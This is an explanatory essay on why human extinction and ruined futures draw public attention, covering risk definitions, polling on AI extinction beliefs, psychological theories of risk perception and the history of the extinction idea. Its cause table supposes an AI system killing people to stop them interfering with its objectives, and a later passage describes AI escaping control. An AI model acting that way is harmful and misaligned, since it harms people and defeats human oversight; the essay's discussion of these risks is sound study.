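# Why human extinction and ruined futures attract public attention

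## What the two questions are, and how attention is measured

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Most people encounter the idea in films, novels, news reports and opinion polls. Researchers study its possible causes, including asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Many also study futures in which people survive but live badly for a very long time.

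Two questions remain open. The first is why human extinction and ruined futures attract public attention. The second is whether a technology that escapes its makers' control stands out from other catastrophes, such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids. The evidence comes from disciplines that seldom cite one another, and includes psychological theories, historical documents, experiments, news and search data, surveys, studies of film audiences, and the polls around one episode in 2026. Some of it counts against the premise of the first question, because extinction attracts very little attention on certain measures.

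### Extinction, near-extinction and degraded futures

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defined an existential risk as a danger that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could bring about "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential". Extinction is only one way for the future to go permanently wrong. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2020), adds two more: an unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change.

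If an asteroid threw up so much dust that no crops grew for years and the last survivors starved, that would be extinction. If a pandemic killed nine people in ten, but some centuries later the survivors' descendants had farms, cities and universities again, that would be near-extinction with recovery. A degraded future doesn't require mass death. A world government that ruled by fear for thousands of years would be enough, which is why the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* lists "permanent global totalitarianism" next to extinction.

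In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the step from 99% to 100% is a far greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it also removes everything that later generations would have done. He expected most people to think the opposite.

The last step is also a hard one for a catastrophe to take. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, split the path to extinction into stages and multiplied their probabilities:

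p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, either by killing everybody or by preventing a long-term recovery. If, for illustration, c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and the chance of a global catastrophe that humanity survives is 1.9%, nineteen times as high. The paper treats e as a separate step because people live all over the planet, some have no outside contact for months at a time, and some have stored several years' food. A survey respondent who agrees that nuclear war would "end humanity" may be thinking of extinction or of a global catastrophe that humanity survives.

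Degraded futures are harder to define than extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a world where progress permanently levels off somewhat above the present level. People in that world might be perfectly content, so "degraded future" here means only a world whose inhabitants live badly, whether after a collapse, under a lasting tyranny or without control over their own affairs. Such worlds have received less discussion than extinction. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most writing on existential risk had dealt only with extinction, and Ord, in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, called extinction "the most striking and most graspable" form of the risk.

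### Sorting catastrophes by cause

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sorted dangers by how many people it takes to cause them, and by what those people know and intend. The table below uses a simpler version of their scheme and adds a row for runaway technology, which they do not treat as a separate class.

| Cause | How it starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Without any human action | A large asteroid strikes the Earth |
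| Deliberate human use | Somebody means to do harm | Terrorists release an engineered virus |
| Side effect | Many people do something for other reasons and the damage builds up | Burning fossil fuels changes the climate |
| Accident | A few people run a risk they know about, and it goes wrong | A faulty warning system sets off a nuclear war |
| Runaway technology | Makers build something that they later cannot steer or stop | An AI system kills people to keep them from interfering with its objectives |

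Every row except the first describes a self-inflicted catastrophe, meaning one that humans cause, whether on purpose or not. When the harm is a side effect, people may not know about it, as with asbestos for many years, or they may know and carry on because no one gains by stopping alone. People changed the climate without knowing it at first, and continued after they knew.

The same danger can have different causes. A nuclear war could start by accident after a false alarm, or deliberately as a conventional war escalates. A pollster who asks about "nuclear war" gets one number covering both, which complicates any comparison between nuclear war and runaway technology.

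Runaway technology is also hard to place in the table. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed a murderous AI system as an "unseen" risk, meaning one that a few people set off without being aware of the potential harm, because nobody yet knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. By 2026 the danger was publicly known as loss of control. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, described it as the possibility that AI models escape their limits and eventually become too capable for humans to control. Under the 2020 definitions, a harm that the makers foresee but do not intend looks more like an accident. It differs from an ordinary accident because the technology keeps acting or spreading when nobody can call it back. An engineered virus that leaks from a laboratory does this too, so it could fit in either of the last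 two rows.

If people do turn out to worry more about technology than about asteroids, they might simply be right about which is the greater risk. Bostrom argued that humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred, but that it has no record of surviving the dangers it is now creating. On his argument, most of the risk in the near future comes from what humans do.

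### Four measures of attention

"Attention" covers several things that researchers measure separately. Exposure is how much news, fiction and talk about a danger reaches people. Choice is what people click on, search for, watch or buy when they could do something else. Concern is how likely or how worrying they say a danger is when asked. Priority is how high they rank it among the issues that matter to them.

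On any of these measures, a danger is more salient the more it stands out from other dangers. Political scientists usually use the word to mean priority. Alex Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), call an issue salient when many people begin to consider it more important. They stress that importance is relative. Voters have limited time and mental energy, so those who start to care more about one issue may care less about others.

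Concern is not limited in the way attention is. In one interview, a person can call nuclear war, climate change and AI all very worrying. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tested this contrast during the COVID-19 pandemic, using people's own reports of their attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China, together with Twitter posts and news coverage. As attention to the virus and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. A drop in headlines or searches is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped being afraid.

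Expressing concern also takes little effort. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them a choice of petitions about the economic effects of AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one. The survey ended with a link to the real petition on Change.org, and about 3% of the sample signed it. The comparison is a little unfair because signing meant leaving the survey and giving a name in public, though small obstacles like these are what separate choice from concern. The petitions also had nothing to do with extinction.

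The same study gives an example of widespread concern despite little exposure. Among respondents who had not read a political statement beforehand, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, though parties in Europe and the United States said little about the subject in their platforms or on social media at the time. Exposure depends on what politicians, editors and film producers choose to put out. They in turn pay attention to their audiences, and Kustov and Dennison leave open whether coverage drives public interest or follows it.

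Priority is the hardest of the four to measure well. Surveys usually use an open question, such as Gallup's (2026) "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and may name several problems. Critics object that the answers reflect both how important an issue is and how bad things are at the moment, with no way to separate the two. A person may care a great deal about schools but not name them because the schools are doing fine. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does little to help. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings drew strikingly similar answers and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". This flaw is serious for extinction, because someone who thinks it is the most important issue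 of all but expects it in thirty years has no reason to call it a problem facing the country today.

### One poll in numbers

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without considering it a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Of all respondents, 25% called extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

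Simple subtraction fills in the remaining groups, as percentages of all the voters in the poll:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction by AI likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not call it likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 93% (25 divided by 27) of the voters who thought extinction by AI likely did not rank AI as a top issue. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the true share could be anywhere from about 89% to 96%.

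Only 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Allowing for rounding, between 4% and 11% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters. We cannot tell from these figures whether expecting extinction makes a person any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. On the rounded figures, two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two had not called extinction likely (bottom left of the table), so they must have ranked it there because of something else about AI, perhaps jobs.

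AI also ranks low on other measures of priority. In Gallup's monthly interviews, the share of American adults who named the advancement of computers or technology as the most important problem rounded to zero in May, June and July 2026, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series puts it at 1% in August and September. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous twelve months. Part of the difference between Gallup's figure and The Argument's 6% must come from method, because Gallup interviewed adults about the country's problems, while The Argument polled registered voters about their top two issues.

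People also give low priority to dangers other than AI. Environment, pollution and climate change together drew 1% in each Gallup reading from April to September, and diseases and viruses never reached 1% in those months. The cost of living and poor government ranked highest, as they usually do. People can still be frightened of a danger they rank far below these problems.

The poll offers qualified evidence that extinction concerns the public. More than a quarter of voters call one version of it likely, which is remarkably many for such a belief, though nearly three-quarters do not. Voters do not treat it as a priority. The poll did not measure exposure, meaning what people read or watch, but The Argument's choice to put the end of humanity in its headline, when it also had findings on jobs and basic income, may be a small piece of evidence about it. The headline's "don't care" goes further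 than the data, because a voter who can pick only two priorities and has rent to pay can leave AI out and still care about it.

The magazine's own analysts, Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the gap exists because the danger stays theoretical until voters see an effect in their own lives. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change its standing. One suggestive result was that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. COVID-19 also fits their account. Kustov and Dennison recall that it became the top concern of voters worldwide once the virus was spreading, and that economic worries climbed back after 2021. Extinction can't change voters' minds in this way because no voters would survive it, so any shift has to come from a smaller disaster or a warning that people believe.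 The Argument finished polling three months before the public warnings by AI researchers that Hall reported in September 2026, so its figures can't show whether those warnings changed opinion.

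## Theories of why catastrophe holds attention or drives it away

Some theories of how people respond to danger predict that the prospect of human extinction will hold their attention, and others predict that they will look away. Psychologists developed almost all of these theories by studying other subjects, such as lost money, flood insurance, nuclear power and drowned birds, so applying them to extinction means extrapolating. Most of the theories also cover only one or two of the four measures of attention, so two theories that seem to conflict can both be right.

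### Negativity bias

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) argued that bad events, such as losing money or receiving criticism, tend to affect people more than comparable good ones. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, traced this bias in humans and animals to both inborn tendencies and experience. In Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse*, the neuroscientist Shmuel Lissek gives the usual evolutionary explanation that animals frightened by any hint of alarm were more likely to survive.

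Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four forms. Bad things affect people more strongly than equivalent good things, people judge a mixture of good and bad to be worse than the sum of its parts, and they draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Bad events also gain force faster than good events as they get closer in space or time, so a catastrophe expected in fifty years should attract much less attention than the same catastrophe expected next spring.

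Studies of news offer modest evidence that people react more strongly to negative stories. In 2019 the political scientists Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir measured how people in 17 countries reacted to news stories. On average, skin conductance and heart rate variability were higher during negative stories. But University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* notes that some countries showed no statistically significant bias and that individuals varied a great deal. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the test in the Netherlands and found only "suggestive evidence" of the effect on skin conductance. Negative stories made participants frown and feel worse, but participants said positive stories aroused them more.

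Sweating in a laboratory doesn't show what people choose to read, but in trials with online headlines, readers also favoured negative words. *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, by the team that ran the trials, calls this result robust. If editors know this, the theory predicts high exposure as well as high choice. It predicts little about concern or priority, and it doesn't explain why extinction should draw more readers than a murder.

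### Dread and unfamiliarity

The American psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of his career studying why people fear some dangers more than others that kill just as many people. For *Rating the Risks*, he and his colleagues asked four groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and experts on risk) to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including power mowers, vaccinations and nuclear power. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

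The experts' risk scores followed the number of deaths per year so closely that they seem to have treated risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Other people's scores correlated only moderately with deaths. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts judged it much less risky.

Part of the reason was how many deaths people imagined in a disastrous year. The researchers multiplied each person's estimate of deaths in an average year by how much worse that person thought a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, the result was above 10,000 deaths for almost 40% of respondents and 100,000 or more for more than a quarter. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

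The participants then rated every item on nine scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far they can control it, how new it is, whether it kills one at a time or many at once, how much they dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of the scales rose and fell together. People usually saw voluntary risks, for example, as well known and controllable. Slovic's team therefore ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the ratings:

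rating of hazard h on scale s ≈ a(s) × F₁(h) + b(s) × F₂(h)

F₁ and F₂ are the hazard's scores on two factors, and a and b measure how strongly a given scale depends on each factor. Two scores per hazard captured nearly as much information as nine ratings, and the factors looked the same in all four groups. Slovic later named them dread risk and unknown risk in *Perception of risk* (1987). There, dread risk covered dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unknown risk covered dangers that seem new, hard to observe and slow to show their harm.

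The theory predicts concern. Nobody in these studies rated extinction, but nearly any cause of it would score high on dread. An AI system beyond anyone's control would also seem new and poorly understood, while people have known about nuclear weapons for eighty years. So the theory gives one reason to expect runaway technology to worry people more than equally deadly dangers they know better.

The League members' and students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread and lethality together with their own estimates of deaths. But a person who has just called nuclear power very risky may also call it dreadful to be consistent, so it is unclear from these correlations whether dread produces the judgment of risk or merely restates it.

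Dread can also spread beyond the people who first feel it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why dangers that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. In their framework, news media, institutions and social groups amplify or weaken information about a danger as they pass it on. Concern can then increase people's exposure to that information, which further increases concern.

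### Availability and fictional evidence

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their demonstrations, most respondents guessed that more English words begin with R than have R as the third letter. More words actually have R as the third letter, but people can search their memory more easily by first letter.

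In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied this research to extinction. He describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the coverage (0.85 and 0.89). The correlation does not show how much the newspapers influenced their readers and how much they catered to them.

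If people judge risks by examples they can recall, human extinction may get less attention because it has never happened. Yudkowsky compares it to flooding. Residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and many refuse insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Similarly, people who lived through COVID-19 might assume that no pandemic could be worse.

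Fiction can supply examples when history has none. Yudkowsky observed that journalists bring up the *Terminator* films when they write about AI, as though the films were a precedent. The journalists know the story is invented, but it comes to mind the way a historical case would. He called this error generalisation from fictional evidence. Availability therefore predicts more concern about dangers that have happened or that films have shown many times than about dangers people have no images of.

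Detail also makes a story more persuasive, even though each added detail makes it less probable. In another experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher probabilities. Extinction "from some cause or other" is more probable than extinction by any single cause, but it makes a worse story because a film needs a specific cause, such as a particular machine, and a specific day.

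Familiar images from films may also make a danger easier to dismiss, so they may raise concern less reliably than images of real events. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, concede in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that *The Matrix* and *Terminator* help people picture AI takeover. But they worry that audiences then treat it as fiction, like superhero villains. They think nuclear war was different when the television film *The Day After* came out in 1983, because viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many older people remembered bombed cities.

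### Curiosity and the wish for an ending

None of this explains why people would pay to watch films about the end of the world. Coltan Scrivener, a psychologist who studies horror audiences, attributes part of the appeal to morbid curiosity, an interest in learning about dangerous things. On this theory, stories let people learn about threats without facing them. The theory predicts that people will choose such stories, some far more than others. Scrivener's questionnaire, published in 2021, covers the minds of dangerous people, violence, injuries to the body and paranormal danger. It doesn't cover global catastrophe, though a zombie film includes most of the subjects it does cover.

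The literary critic Frank Kermode argued in *The Sense of an Ending* (1967) that people live in the middle of history and want a beginning and an end that would give the middle a meaning. His example was a clock, whose identical sounds we hear as "tick" and "tock", a beginning and an end, because we want the interval between them to have a form. The same wish keeps apocalyptic prophecy alive after a predicted date passes and nothing happens, since believers can calculate a new one.

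Susan Sontag's essay "The Imagination of Disaster" (1965) argues that the science fiction films of the Cold War eased two fears their audiences lived with, of endless banality and of unimaginable terror. Scenes of ruined cities took viewers out of their dull routines, and a plot with a monster and a rescue made nuclear destruction bearable to think about. She didn't think this was healthy. On her account, watching many fictional catastrophes may make people care less about the real one.

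Kermode's theory implies that a degraded future, such as a tyranny that lasts ten thousand years, should hold an audience less well than extinction because it has no ending, unless a writer adds a rebellion. But the child psychiatrist and novelist Steven Schlozman told Scientific American that the world after the disaster fascinates people most. His young patients imagined shooting zombies and never going to school again, so they were picturing their own survival rather than extinction. Lissek proposed that people also take comfort in a known date because it makes the threat predictable. In his experiments, people relaxed when they could predict an electric shock.

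Enjoying such stories doesn't require believing them. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide said that the end of the world was near, and 8% named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans, as people might if they expected never to have to repay them. Levy concludes that most of them were playing along. The inference is plausible for a Mayan prophecy, but people also fail to act on sincere beliefs, especially when they can't see anything useful to do. Levy doesn't extend it to climate scientists, some of whom have decided against having children.

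### The size of the stakes

People may also attend to extinction simply because it would be very bad. This account needs no special psychology. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For a 0.1% risk to 8 billion people:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

If risks are measured by expected deaths, a 0.1% risk of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of eight million people. Anyone who accepts even that small probability has a reason to pay attention.

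Extinction doesn't always come first in this calculation. Suppose there is also a 1.9% chance of a global catastrophe that would kill one person in ten. Its expected deaths are 0.019 × 800,000,000, or 15.2 million, nearly twice as many as for extinction. Extinction ranks higher only if we count something besides the people now alive, such as the later generations Parfit had in mind.

For one person, a 0.1% risk of human extinction is a 0.1% risk of dying in it, far below the chance of dying from heart disease. A voter who thinks only of her own household could therefore be well informed and still rank extinction low.

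The account explains people's concern better than their priorities. If stakes determined priority, people who expect extinction would rank its cause much higher than other people do. In The Argument's poll, voters who said AI was likely to cause human extinction were not clearly more inclined than other voters to treat AI as a top issue. Perhaps they think politicians could do nothing about it. Otherwise, the stakes had little effect on their priorities.

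### Insensitivity to numbers

Feelings may not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In the best-known experiment, which Yudkowsky retells, researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would pay for protective nets. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

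Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues argued that respondents imagine one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that their feeling about that bird determines how much they would pay, regardless of how many birds are involved. The result is less absurd than it looks, because each group saw only one of the three numbers and could not compare them.

Human lives don't escape the effect. When researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of 600, the amount that people would pay to remove it rose by a factor of four. Other work, by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, suggests that people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale:

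strength of feeling = k × log₁₀(deaths)

On that scale, every tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of feeling. A disaster that killed 80 million people would score 7.9k and one that killed all 8 billion would score 9.9k, so a hundred times as many deaths would produce only about a quarter more feeling.

Slovic calls the loss of feeling about large numbers of victims psychic numbing. In a 2007 article on why people fail to act against genocide, he argued that compassion can shrink as the number of victims rises, rather than just grow more slowly, because people have no individual to care about in a crowd. Yudkowsky thought that extinction might change the kind of response as well as its strength. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and wonder aloud whether the human species deserves to survive.

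One experiment in his essay suggests that extinction could be an exception. Respondents gave an airport safety measure an average support score of 13.6 out of 20 when it would save "98% of 150 lives", but only 10.4 when it would save "150 lives". A percentage has a ceiling, so people can tell that 98% is a lot. Extinction means the death of 100% of humanity, which may be easier to grasp than half a billion deaths. Schubert and colleagues have since asked people directly how much worse extinction is than near-extinction.

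Insensitivity to numbers predicts that extinction will get only slightly more concern and priority than a much smaller disaster, but not that people will ignore either one. Avoidance needs a different explanation, and research described in a forum post, *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, may provide one. In that research, the larger and more complex a problem looked, the more people avoided learning about it and the more they trusted institutions such as the government to handle it.

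### The limited pool of worry

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in the early 1990s that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about one danger should drop when another becomes more pressing. The psychologist Elke Weber later applied the idea to climate change. In the pandemic study by Sisco and colleagues, attention followed this pattern but worry did not. The theory therefore fits what people encounter and prioritize better than how much they worry.

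It predicts that attention to extinction will fall during a war or a spell of high inflation and partly recover when things are quiet. It also predicts that extinction, which has no due date, will usually get less attention than pressing concerns such as rent. Trippenbach and colleagues add two obstacles specific to AI. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

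The limited-pool theory predicts that people will give low priority to any distant problem, including pension reform, so finding that they give extinction low priority is a weak test of the theory.

### Terror management theory

According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced in 1986, people know that they will die and would be terrified if they dwelt on it. They protect themselves with self-esteem and with a cultural worldview, such as a religion or nationalism, that gives their lives a meaning beyond death. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly, which psychologists call the mortality salience effect.

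Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why warnings about extinction by AI haven't mobilised the public. They argue that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention because it is bold, but then triggers defences that lead most of them to dismiss it. The thought of extinction might even be more threatening than the thought of one's own death, since extinction would also destroy the nation, the church and the grandchildren through which people hope to live on.

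The central effect has a poor record in large replications. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes how 21 American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. Participants wrote about either their own death or a neutral subject, then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical of it. The theory predicts that thoughts of death will increase the preference for the pro-American writer. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure that the team had developed with several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own without expert advice.

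Neither group found the effect. Across more than 2,000 participants, the difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) excluded some of the data from the published version, which left 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, and again did not reproduce the effect.

Defenders of the theory replied that one of the original authors had warned beforehand that they would not run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when an essay about America could mean something unusual to participants. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski also objected to the analysis. They argued that the research plan had called for at least 40 participants in each condition, and that the effect became statistically significant once they excluded laboratories with fewer.

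Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tested that objection by analysing the data under 45 combinations of rules for whom to include. Forty-three gave evidence against the effect, and the other two favoured it only weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. Under the critics' rules, the estimated effect did grow as the sample narrowed to the people who should show it most if the theory is right, from 0.08 for everyone to 0.18 for participants who identified strongly with America. But that last group had only 225 people, about a tenth of the original sample, and its estimate was compatible with no effect. The effect may exist in those people, but these data can't establish it.

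How much one failed replication matters depends on the rest of the literature. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies of the effect using several statistical methods, which often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advised future researchers to expect a correlation of 0.18, or a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is more than twice the upper end of the Many Labs 4 interval.

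Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the same review. One method estimated that the average study, counting unpublished ones, had an 8% chance of a statistically significant result, with an interval from 5% to 17%. Studies of a nonexistent effect would get significant results 5% of the time by chance, so the estimate leaves open the possibility that there is no effect.

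Other results are mixed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports failed replications with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues pooled 64 results on whether reminders of death push people towards whichever social norm is on their minds. They found a small-to-medium effect, but also signs that publication bias or flexible analysis had inflated it.

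Researchers can at least make people think about death by reminding them of it. Rife and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 participants in 11 countries. Supporters of the theory often find defensive reactions only after a delay, which they explain by saying that people first suppress thoughts of death and that these thoughts later return. But Rife and colleagues found such thoughts closest to mind immediately after the reminder. A commentary, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, treats this contradiction as serious.

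This weakens the argument that terror management drives people away from news of extinction, though it doesn't disprove that people avoid such news. The failed experiments tested whether reminders of death make people more patriotic. Turning off a frightening programme is a simpler reaction that may not involve any unconscious defence of one's culture. A study of avoidance would have to offer people the programme and record whether they watched.

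### Which theories can be true together

Several of these theories are compatible. Negativity bias or morbid curiosity would explain why someone clicks on a headline about human extinction, and a limited pool of worry would explain why the same person could tell Gallup later that day that the country's main problem is the cost of living. Dread and insensitivity to numbers are also compatible, because both allow people to respond more to what a danger is like than to how many people it would kill.

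Other pairs of theories make conflicting predictions. Morbid curiosity predicts that people will seek out stories of mass death, while avoidance of death predicts that they will shun them. Both could be right if fiction feels safe and news does not. Slovic's theory predicts that people will worry more about a danger if it is unfamiliar, while availability predicts that they will worry less because no example comes to mind. Public reaction to a new technology that few films have shown would help distinguish between these two. The stakes account predicts that concern will rise in proportion to expected deaths, but insensitivity to numbers predicts that it will not.

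In the table, a dash means that the theory makes no clear prediction for extinction on that measure.

| Theory | Exposure | Choice | Concern | Priority | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity bias | High | High | – | – | Readers choose good news as often as bad |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | – | – | High, especially for new technology | – | Familiar, controllable dangers worry people just as much |
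| Availability | – | – | High where events or films supply images | – | Concern does not follow coverage or fiction |
| Morbid curiosity | – | High | – | – | Curious people avoid disaster stories |
| Wish for an ending | High in fiction | High | Low, on Sontag's account | – | Endless tyranny draws audiences as well as extinction does |
| Large stakes | High | High | High | High | People who expect extinction rank it no higher than others do |
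| Insensitivity to numbers | – | – | Barely above smaller disasters | Barely above smaller disasters | Responses grow in proportion to deaths |
| Limited pool of worry | Falls in other crises | – | Falls in other crises | Low | Attention to one danger leaves the rest unchanged |
| Terror management | – | Low after a first glance | Low | Low | Reminders of death make people seek out the subject |

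## How human extinction became a public subject

People have predicted the end of the world for as long as they have been writing, but historians have found almost nobody before the eighteenth century who took seriously the idea that humanity could disappear permanently, with nothing to follow. Negativity bias and dread presumably affected ancient Romans as much as they affect people today, so these responses alone are probably not enough to make human extinction interesting.

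The surviving documents mostly show what writers thought. Regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so we have to judge earlier public interest from newspapers, diaries, book sales and reports of crowds.

### Apocalypse and extinction

In a religious apocalypse, the end of the world has a purpose. God gives the good and the wicked what they deserve, and usually somebody survives to see it. In extinction, everyone dies, the universe carries on, and nothing that follows has any meaning for human beings.

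Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of the idea of human extinction, explained in Salon (2023) that Christians expect the world to be transformed and everyone to exist forever, believers with God and the unrepentant suffering in hell. Asking a medieval Christian whether humanity could go extinct, Torres wrote, would have been like asking whether circles can have corners. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, an article adapted from his book *X-Risk*, similarly distinguishes extinction from older stories about the end of the world. He finds no ancient myth in which the universe continues without any people or gods to give it value, and none in which the end of the world is meaningless.

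The German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about the atomic bomb, used the term "naked apocalypse" in *Apocalypse without Kingdom* for an end without a purpose, a downfall with no kingdom of God to follow. He thought that hardly anyone had considered such an end before, except natural philosophers who speculated about the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

The crowds that gather to hear a preacher announce the apocalypse are poor evidence that extinction would draw crowds, because the preacher also offers them something to do about it, and perhaps a reward. Frank Kermode's theory that people want an ending to give meaning to what comes before it also fits apocalypse much better than extinction.

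### When extinction became thinkable

Thomas Moynihan argues that an old belief about nature kept people from seeing that humanity could go extinct. The belief, which philosophers call the principle of plenitude, is that nature never leaves a real possibility unfulfilled forever. He described one version of the reasoning to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities of all*. It held that only what sometimes happens is possible, and since nobody has ever known the species around us not to exist, they must exist necessarily and cannot perish. He said people repeated this argument until some point in the 1800s.

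The ancient philosophers Plato and Lucretius wrote about destruction on an enormous scale, Plato of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier versions of humanity and Lucretius of humankind perishing, but both expected whatever nature lost to return eventually. After Copernicus, many educated people believed that other planets were inhabited too, so the loss of one world didn't seem final.

In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) credits three sciences with making human extinction a public subject. Geologists found evidence of past catastrophes on Earth. People who studied population began to treat humanity as a single species whose numbers could fall, and in 1721 Montesquieu wrote of humanity dying out through infertility. Mathematicians developed probability theory, which let people reason about events that had never happened.

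Fossils did much to weaken the old argument. By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, and if those animals could vanish for good, there was no obvious reason why humans could not. A few writers had already reached that conclusion, including Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, our species would disappear irreversibly with it. Others still hoped that humanity would recover from a catastrophe. The astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, for example, thought that civilisation would re-emerge after a collision with a comet.

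Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) starts with the Greek philosophers before Socrates. One of them, Xenophanes, believed that the land would one day dissolve into the sea, killing everyone, and that human life would then begin again. Christianity later made extinction unthinkable for about 1,500 years. Torres counts four ruptures in Western thinking since then, three of them in the past 80 years. The first came in the nineteenth century, as Christianity lost its influence over educated people and physicists concluded that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable.

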